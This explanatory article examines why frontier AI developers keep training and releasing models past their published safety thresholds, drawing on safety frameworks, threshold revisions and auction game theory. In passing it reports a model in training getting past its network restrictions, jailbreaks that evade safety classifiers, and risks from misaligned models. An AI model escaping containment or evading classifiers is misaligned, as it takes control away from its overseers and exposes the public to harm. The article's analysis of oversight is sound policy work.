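# Why AI developers keep investing past their own safety thresholds

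## AI developers, their safety thresholds and the race between them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Several of these companies publish safety thresholds, which are points at which they have committed in advance to add protections or stop. The thresholds concern severe harms, such as a cyberattack that runs without human direction or help with making a biological weapon. Developers have reached or come near a number of these thresholds since 2023, and have usually continued to train larger models and buy more computing power. Game theorists have long studied a similar pattern in auctions where bidders keep raising past the point at which anyone can profit. Their models offer one explanation for the AI case, though developers give other reasons.

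### The developers and the gaps between them

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are the American developers that matter most here, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train frontier models. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists the Chinese developers as the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. According to the transcript, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

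Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026 that the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and that Chinese models usually trail by six to twelve months. Estimates of the Chinese lag from outside the AI companies fall in or near his range. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models now score about as well as American models did six and a half months ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of about seven months, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The essay suggests adding roughly two months to estimate the true American lead, because Epoch counts from public release and American developers often keep their best models in-house for months.

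The lag also depends on what the leading developers do. The top US laboratories have roughly sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that ChinaTalk draws on, estimates that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about thirteen months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence for this breakdown is thin. If it is roughly right, slower progress in the US would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy, so a six-month pause would shorten the US lead by less than six months.

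American developers' leads over one another leave less time for a pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and so probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A four-month pause is about as long as that lead.

### Where a developer commits its money

Building and selling a model takes money at several points, and at each of them the developer can decide whether to go on.

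A developer first spends money on data centres, including buildings, electricity and specialised chips, most of which it has to arrange well before it knows what its next model will be able to do. It then pretrains the model, which learns to predict text from an enormous body of examples. Pretraining can take months and use tens of thousands of chips, Amodei said in a 2024 interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and further training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. After testing the model, the company may use it internally, sometimes to help build its successor. Release to customers comes last, and the model brings in no revenue until then.

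OpenAI sorts these steps into three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In the research stage, it trains and tests a model inside sandboxes, which are computer environments cut off from the rest of the world. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, outsiders do. A model needs a safety review before it moves up a stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also proposed a check during training, which would require developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

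Since the stages are separate, "pausing" can mean several things. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and began waiting fourteen days before using a new advanced model to help build the next, but it continued its existing product lines. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay, and that nobody outside the company can check the original date for pretraining. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September,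 according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

A developer can forecast what a model will be able to do and test it partway through training, but the firmest evidence of whether it crosses a safety threshold comes after it has been trained. By then the chips are in place and the developer has paid most of the training bill. The remaining work costs comparatively little and brings in nearly all of the income.

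### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names dangerous abilities and the protections it considers necessary for each. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came soon after, and in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and put mitigations in place, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The policies that followed differ a good deal. According to a later edition of the report, Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains more than most, while xAI and a smaller company, Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores.

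One capability threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models with that ability, Anthropic commits to maintaining safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The main ones are classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) describes its plans on its policy page, where the classifier updates its score while the answer is being written so it can act before the answer is complete. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the classifiers. It restricts access to the model's weights, the numbers that make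 up the trained model, because a thief who copied them would have the model without the classifiers.

These safeguards all concern who can use or steal the model, and none limits what Anthropic may spend on the next one. OpenAI's framework has the same basic design. *Path to Astra*, the company's September 2026 post that placed a model at its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, describes that level as a reason for stronger safeguards. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework went further by including a commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but the company has since narrowed that commitment.

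These policies are mostly voluntary, and developers rewrite them often. Anthropic's July 2026 version was its ninth in under three years.

### A game with two developers

A small example can introduce the vocabulary of game theory. Two developers, A and B, are the *players*. Each has a model near a safety threshold and must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pause or continue. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player likes an outcome overall, including profit, influence and the fear of catastrophe. The numbers below are invented, and A's payoff comes first.

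| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Continuing is therefore A's *best reply* in both cases, and B faces the same numbers. So even if neither player is reckless or confused, both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. This outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. A game with this structure is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

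If a developer that continues alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it fears its own model more than it values the lead, the game becomes an *assurance game*. A still does best to continue if B continues, but if B pauses, A now does best to pause, since 3 beats 2. The game has an equilibrium in which both pause and another in which both continue, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

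Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will pause. Pausing gives A an average payoff of 3p, and continuing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so pausing is better when p is above one half. At exactly one half, A does equally well either way. This produces a third equilibrium, in which each developer in effect tosses a fair coin and neither can do better by changing its own strategy. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a *mixed strategy*. Mixed strategies seem contrived in this game, but they become important in auctions, where a rival can beat a predictable bidder by bidding slightly more.

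More generally, if c is the payoff from continuing alone, A should pause only when p is greater than 1/(4 − c). When c is 2.5, A must think B is more than two-thirds likely to pause. As c approaches 3, A must be almost certain. Once c passes 3, A should continue even if it is certain that B will pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Both p and c are hard to estimate for real developers. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI has said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, which amounts to saying that it does not know p. The company also said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but it gave no figure for c. Amodei recommends a wait of sixty to ninety days for the whole industry, and Reuters reads the shorter, fourteen-day wait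 at Anthropic as a sign of pressure from investors and from the race. But a developer in either game would rather have everyone pause than no one, so its call for a rule that binds all rivals does not show which game it thinks it is in. The test would be whether it paused once it trusted the others to pause.

### Sunk costs and the puzzle

A *sunk cost* is money already spent that no later choice can recover. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on training a model, and the safeguards it needs for release would cost another $100 million. If the developer expects $300 million in revenue, releasing the model makes financial sense even though the project as a whole loses money. If the safeguards would cost $400 million, release no longer makes financial sense, regardless of the billion already spent. Going ahead anyway to avoid "wasting" that billion would be *escalation of commitment*,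 which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been invested. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer that continues after heavy spending is making this mistake or simply has a finished model that now costs little to sell.

Developers seldom stop investing when their models reach safety thresholds that the developers set themselves. Each company chooses which abilities count as dangerous and usually judges for itself whether a model has them. Continued investment is therefore puzzling, because a company that did not intend to stop at a threshold could have declined to set one. The two pauses of autumn 2026 show that developers can stop, at least for a while, but neither happened because a model had reached a published capability threshold. OpenAI paused after a containment failure, and Amodei described Anthropic's pause as a proactive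 step that no incident had prompted.

There are several possible explanations. The thresholds may be working as written, if they require only a safeguard and the developer supplies it. The race may resemble an auction in which the losers also pay, so a developer that drops out gives up the prize without recovering its bid. Developers may distrust one another, as in the games above, or they may have fallen into escalation of commitment, or shareholders may be pushing them. Anthropic argues from marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds given what its rivals do. It says that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that a company that races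 in order to lead on safety also induces its rivals to race. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same company, and they call for different remedies. For example, a rule that binds every developer would help if the problem is distrust, but would do much less if the problem is a board's reluctance to write off a training run.

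## What counts as continuing past a safety threshold

Nearly every developer whose model reaches a safety threshold continues in some way, so saying that a company "continued" is not very informative. The company may have released the model after adding the protections it promised, released it without them, or rewritten the threshold first. Four kinds of conduct need separate names because they differ in whether they break the developer's own rules.

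- *Safeguarded crossing.* A model reaches a threshold, the developer has the required safeguards in place, and work goes on. Frontier safety frameworks allow this.
- *Unsafeguarded crossing.* Work goes on although the safeguards are missing, or nobody has shown that they hold up. This is a breach if the framework makes the safeguards a condition of going on. If the framework only lists them as plans, it may not be.
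- *Revision.* The developer rewrites the threshold, or the duty attached to it, as its models get close. This breaks no rule as long as the developer follows its own procedure for changes. At Anthropic, the board approves changes and the company publishes them by the day they take effect.
- *Withheld release.* The developer keeps a model from the public but goes on training it or using it internally. This is a breach only if the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

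One case can belong under several of these headings.

### Crossings with and without safeguards

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still made training and deployment conditional on measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible for Claude Opus 4", although it had been possible for earlier models. The company did not claim that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for help with weapons. If the model had reached it, Anthropic continued past the threshold with safeguards in place.

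Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect eight days before the company met its ASL-3 security standard, and it relaxed that standard by narrowing the list of thieves against whom the model's weights had to be protected. The policy had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 left out all sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the danger from weapons comes mainly from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which a jailbreak makes likelier than a theft does, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable for that particular danger, but Anthropic still met a weaker standard than the one it had originally set.

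OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. In the system card (the safety document published with a model), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the safeguards for that level anyway. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, so if the safeguards worked as described, this too was a safeguarded crossing.

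The rules are stricter at OpenAI's "Critical" level. Under the April 2025 framework, a Critical model needed safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and two days later it began rolling the model out to selected customers. If OpenAI's new safeguards met a Critical standard, the release complied with the April 2025 text and Astra was a safeguarded crossing. Otherwise, the text called for a halt and the release was a breach. The framework left OpenAI to judge whether the safeguards met that standard.

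Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which thresholds its developer has set. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so a model as good at hacking as Astra would not cross one by having that ability. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to qualify. One threshold in xAI's August 2025 framework was based on behaviour and required the released system to answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions. A model can become far more capable without crossing a threshold of that kind.

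CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for models that can help people with basic technical training, covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A second threshold, CB-2, covers new kinds. Anthropic has placed its strongest models at CB-1 but not CB-2. In August 2026 it disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then raised its estimate of the past risk at CB-1, though no higher than "low".

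So for a time Anthropic was past a safety threshold, at least partly without the required safeguards, and didn't know it. At least five of the gap's eleven months must have fallen before February 2026, while the firmer commitment in version 2.2 still applied. It is less clear whether the gap breached that commitment, because the commitment depended on whether the risk stayed acceptable, and Anthropic's own rating implies that it did. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to track and report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards, as it did in the disclosure.

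### Revised thresholds

Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. Under the previous wording, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing make and use a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must enable a well-resourced team to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

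Two weeks later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed CB-2. Significant help to a capable team was part of the old test but is not enough under the new one, so the rewording may be why Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. But the new definition is also easier to meet in one respect, because it includes weapons about as bad as COVID-19, while the old one required a weapon far worse. Readers would need Anthropic's test results to tell which change mattered more for Mythos 5.

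The threshold for automated research and development (R&D) has changed more often. It covers AI systems that could take over or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic tests for it in AI research, where faster progress would bring the other dangers sooner.

| Policy version | What a crossing required |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Lower threshold: a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Upper threshold: a model could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective computing power. |
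| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation. |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must be likely, where 3.1 asked only that it be possible. |

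Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research centre GovAI, that this also removed Anthropic's duty to write an "affirmative case" when a model reached that threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 instead recommends that all developers in the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the remaining threshold, but Anthropic does not promise to follow that recommendation unilaterally.

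The later changes are easier to see with symbols. Let *r* be the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, *c* the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and *h* the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Version 3.1 required

r ≥ 2c,

and version 3.4 requires

r ≥ 2c and r ≥ 2h.

Pace here means how quickly gains multiply. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

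Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to half its previous best pace, so that c = 0.5 and h = 1, while AI keeps actual progress at r = 1. The condition in version 3.1 holds, because 1 = 2 × 0.5, but the condition in version 3.4 fails, because 1 is less than 2. Any numbers that meet the condition in version 3.4 also meet the one in version 3.1, so on this point the July revision could only make the threshold harder to reach.

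Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications, with some substantive changes to better reflect its original intent. For July, it gave a more specific reason. If AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, Anthropic argued, there may be no reason to expect progress to speed up further, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, faster each time). It added that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

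Critics suspect that developers change their safety thresholds because their models are getting close to them. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accuses Anthropic of abandoning many earlier commitments in version 3.0, including its pledge not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. The timing gives the suspicion some support, since Anthropic defined the automated-R&D threshold in three different ways in under five months, while its research was speeding up. Its February 2026 risk report rated the danger from automated R&D as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

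Defenders of revising thresholds reply that the early definitions were poor because companies wrote them before anyone had much experience measuring the abilities in question, and that keeping a bad threshold for consistency would protect nobody. Anthropic had made a similar correction in October 2024, when it demoted a threshold for autonomous replication (a model copying itself and surviving without human help) to a checkpoint because it had decided that the abilities it first named did not call for ASL-3. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic always kept the right to revise its policy, even if many people came to see the commitments as binding.

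The reason for the July change makes sense if the concern is runaway acceleration. It fits less well with the threshold's opening description, which still covers AI that dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams. A laboratory that would progress half as fast without AI seems to match that description, whether or not its overall pace is rising.

Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its automated-R&D threshold counts against the simplest suspicion, that the company revises its thresholds only to avoid crossing them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the wording through successive drafts of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A company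 trying only to avoid crossing its thresholds would hardly have declared this one met four months after making it stricter. Anthropic also relied on the words "or expect", which it had added in April.

But by then, declaring a crossing had fewer consequences for Anthropic. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's arguments for version 3.0 was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare crossings, because a crossing could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy instead attaches a list of plans to the threshold, including ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development that other AI systems check for threats, and better internal attempts to break the company's own safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic marked the last of these complete on 6 October, nearly three months early. None of the plans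 is a condition for continuing, so Anthropic could continue after 10 November without breaching the policy even if the rest were unfinished. The changes to the duties therefore affect what Anthropic does next more than the changes to the definition do.

### Withheld release

Withholding a release changes who can use a model, but the developer can still build the next one unless it also stops pretraining. For example, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic was pausing general releases. The company also delayed its next pretraining run.

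Some frameworks let a company keep developing a model that has crossed a threshold, as long as it holds back release. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the company would not release a model that reached "high" risk, but it would stop development only at "critical". OpenAI's High level similarly requires safeguards to be ready before deployment. This is sensible for dangers that come from customers, such as a novice asking for help with a pathogen, because outsiders can't get instructions from a model they can't query. A thief could still steal the weights, however.

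Automated R&D is different because the danger arises inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises an eleven-week investigation by METR, which traced the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 (all codenames), between July and October 2026. Employees using the most capable one estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal self-reports, and people tend to misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. But even a much smaller gain would mean withholding these models from customers did little to slow the process the threshold was meant to catch.

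Version 3.4 permits this kind of internal use. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated R&D or misalignment than any model it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within thirty days, but it can keep using the model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, by contrast, required safeguards to cover a Critical model's development, so withholding the model from release would not have been enough.

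### Why crossings are hard to establish

Capability tests are more useful for ruling out a danger than for confirming it. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task almost certainly cannot do the real one, but a model that passes might still fail in a real laboratory, where the work is longer and messier. Once a model passes every test the developer has, the tests have *saturated*, meaning they can no longer rule out the ability but do not confirm it either.

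By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated R&D had saturated. In its risk report that month, Anthropic still concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but according to SiliconANGLE, it said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

Developers often respond to this uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous before they know that it is. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones for a similar purpose, and in 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the main one. This caution is welcome, but it makes the public record harder to interpret. A developer may declare a crossing only because it can no longer rule one out, and a count of declarations will include models that never had the dangerous ability.

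For automated R&D, the developer also has to measure how fast progress is and decide how much of it to credit to AI. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold requires a factor of two, which is well inside that range. METR's comparison period also differs slightly from the policy's baseline. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

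The answer also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. When a developer withholds models, outsiders therefore lack the evidence they would need to spot a crossing.

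Even people with good access disagree about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated, according to Zinner, that the report's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July, a week after the final rewording, had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by that date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public findings on 6 November as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. She works at METR but was writing for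 herself, without access to the unredacted report.

Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on a forecast. The system card for its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the company's future pace. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past this threshold, but it is unclear how this duty applies when the determination rests on models that the company expects to build.

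A company that acts on forecasts can respond sooner than one that waits for benchmark results, which describe research that has already happened. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

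The developer also judges itself. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Williams and Freund describe the general arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August even includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

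METR's access to internal data was an attempt to do better, and it partly worked. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is plausible and applies to any threshold defined by the pace of research, because the best evidence that a developer has crossed it is also the most useful to a rival.

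### A working definition

From here on, a developer *continues past a safety threshold* when it has concluded that it has reached a threshold it published, or can no longer rule this out, and then goes on training, using or releasing models at that level, or spending on more capable ones. If the developer has since changed the threshold, the wording in force when it began training the model in question applies. Requiring proof of a dangerous ability would exclude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and requiring a breach of the developer's policy would exclude nearly every case. Continuing in this sense may be entirely within that policy, and whether the required safeguards were in place is a separate question for each case.

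## Auctions in which the losers also pay

Economists model races to develop a product as auctions in which the losers also pay, because a company that drops out has already spent its money. The three standard versions are the dollar auction, in which bidders openly raise one another; the all-pay auction, in which each bidder makes a single secret bid; and the war of attrition, in which each side pays for as long as it stays in. In all three, bidders who calculate correctly can together spend as much as the prize is worth.

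### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, proposed auctioning a dollar bill in five-cent steps. The highest bidder gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their own bid and gets nothing. According to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), Shubik recommended playing with a large crowd at a party, when spirits are high and people have not started calculating. Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015) note in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* that the bill usually sells for well over its face value.

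Suppose that Ann has bid 90 cents and Ben has bid 95. If Ann stops, she loses 90 cents. If she raises to $1.00 and Ben stops, she pays a dollar for a dollar and breaks even. If she raises, Ben bids again and she then gives up, she loses the full dollar. Let q be the probability that Ben stops after her raise. In cents, raising is better than stopping when

−100 + 100q > −90,

which means when q is above 10%. She is risking another 10 cents for a chance at a dollar.

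The bidding might instead have reached $1.90 for Ann and $1.95 for Ben. Stopping now costs her $1.90. Raising to $2.00 costs her $2.00, less the dollar if Ben stops, so it is better when

−200 + 100q > −190,

and again q has to be above 10%. For any prize v, any step δ and any earlier bid b, the condition is −(b + 2δ) + qv > −b. The b cancels, leaving q > 2δ/v.

Ann ignores what she has already spent, so she isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which people often blame for escalation in this game. She would make the same choice if someone had just refunded her $1.90. A bidder who does commit the fallacy may go on even longer. But an observer can't conclude that either bidder is making a mistake just because both have bid more than the prize is worth.

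Whether Ben will stop depends on his own calculation, which has the same form whenever he is behind. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, show that the two bidders' calculations are consistent in an equilibrium where the trailing bidder raises with probability 1 − 2δ/v. With five-cent steps (δ) and a dollar prize (v), that is 90% at every price. The leader then has a 10% chance of winning the dollar immediately and otherwise falls behind, a position worth nothing, so leading is worth 10 cents. Moving from second place into the lead also costs 10 cents, so the trailing bidder is indifferent between raising and stopping, and is willing to choose at random.

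After opening bids of five and ten cents, this rule produces nine more raises on average. Each raise adds ten cents to the pair's combined bids, so the auctioneer collects $1.05 on average. The top bid passes a dollar in roughly one auction in seven.

Shubik conjectured that rational play would bring in more than the prize is worth. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that the average revenue, calculated before the first bid, can't exceed the prize's value. Anyone can guarantee a payoff of zero by never bidding, so no bidder would accept an expected loss. The average of $1.05 applies only after a second player has entered. If that player enters with probability x, the auctioneer's average revenue is 5 + 100x cents, and the first player is willing to open as long as x is no higher than 95%. The auctioneer averages exactly a dollar if x is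 95%, but receives only five cents if x is zero, because the first player then wins unopposed.

Every value of x from zero to 95% gives an equilibrium, so real players have a hard time coordinating on one. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation people see in classrooms may be a failure of rational players to coordinate. Their explanation is plausible, but a psychological account would also fit the same bidding, and the prices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

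Bidders in this game also have trouble keeping to limits they set in advance. Ann might decide at the start to stop at 90 cents. When she gets there, her earlier bids are sunk, and a small raise would put her in front. If she now thinks Ben is more than 10% likely to quit, she does better to break her limit. Ødegaard and Zheng call this a time-inconsistency problem, meaning that a plan that looked best beforehand no longer does when the time comes to carry it out.

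With three bidders, one who has fallen behind can wait while the other two raise each other and then jump to the front. In the equilibria that Ødegaard and Zheng (2022) describe, where every bidder pays its own highest bid, the player in third place keeps trying to catch up until the gap reaches a critical size. At that point the player in second place holds back and lets the third move ahead. If the second raised instead, the third would give up for good once it fell a step further behind, and the remaining two-way contest would be worth nothing to whoever was trailing in it. Once two leaders have emerged, the three players together keep more of the prize than they would if the third had dropped out.

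### Known budgets

The dollar auction has a solution without escalation if both bidders have limited budgets and know each other's. *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) derives it for two players who cannot collude or make threats, and who do not bid when bidding would leave them no better or worse off. If the prize is $1, bids are in multiples of five cents, and each player has $2.50, the first player should open with 60 cents and the other should not bid.

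The argument runs backwards from the largest possible bid.

- A bid of 50 wins, because the rival has no money to top it.
- A player who has already bid 31 can reach 50 for another 19, which is worth paying for a prize of 20. A rival who has bid 30 or less would need at least 20 more to get to 50, so it gives up. A bid of 31 is therefore as good as a bid of 50.
- A player who has bid 12 can reach 31 for another 19, by the same reasoning, while a rival who has bid nothing would have to pay 31. So 12 also wins.
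- From zero, a bid of 12 costs less than the prize, and the first player makes it. The player pays 60 cents, receives a dollar and keeps 40 cents.

The winning bids are 19 units apart, one less than the prize. With a prize of s units and a budget of b units, the opening bid is one more than the remainder when (b − 1) is divided by (s − 1). Here the prize is 20 units and the budget is 50, so the remainder is 11 and the opening bid is 12. O'Neill concludes that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, is "not innately a trap", and that it exploits some irrationality in how people bid.

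A one-unit change in the players' budgets can greatly change the opening bid. If both players have 57 units, the first bidder opens at 19 and makes a profit of five cents. If both have 58, the first bidder opens at one unit and makes 95 cents.

An invented example shows what can happen when the players are wrong about each other's money. Suppose the prize is 20 units, worth one dollar. Ann has 50 units and assumes Ben has the same, while Ben has 57 and assumes Ann has the same. Ann opens at 12. Ben calculates that the winning opening bid is 19, so he bids that and expects her to quit. Ann then bids 31, expecting Ben to quit, and Ben bids 38, expecting the same of her. Ann bids all 50 of her units, and Ben wins with 57. After the opening, each bid committed the bidder to paying 19 more units for a prize of 20, and together they have paid $5.35 for a dollar. Sensible players would start to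 revise their beliefs after the first surprise, but they would no longer have a simple rule to follow.

A more basic problem is that a player who runs out of money may be able to raise more, which leaves no largest bid for the argument to start from. *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (2011) models an auction of this kind, in which two agents, Ann and Ben, take turns bidding and no rule ends the bidding. In one equilibrium, Ann always raises and Ben always quits. In another, the roles are reversed, and the rules do not determine which equilibrium the players are in. If each believes the other will quit, both keep bidding.

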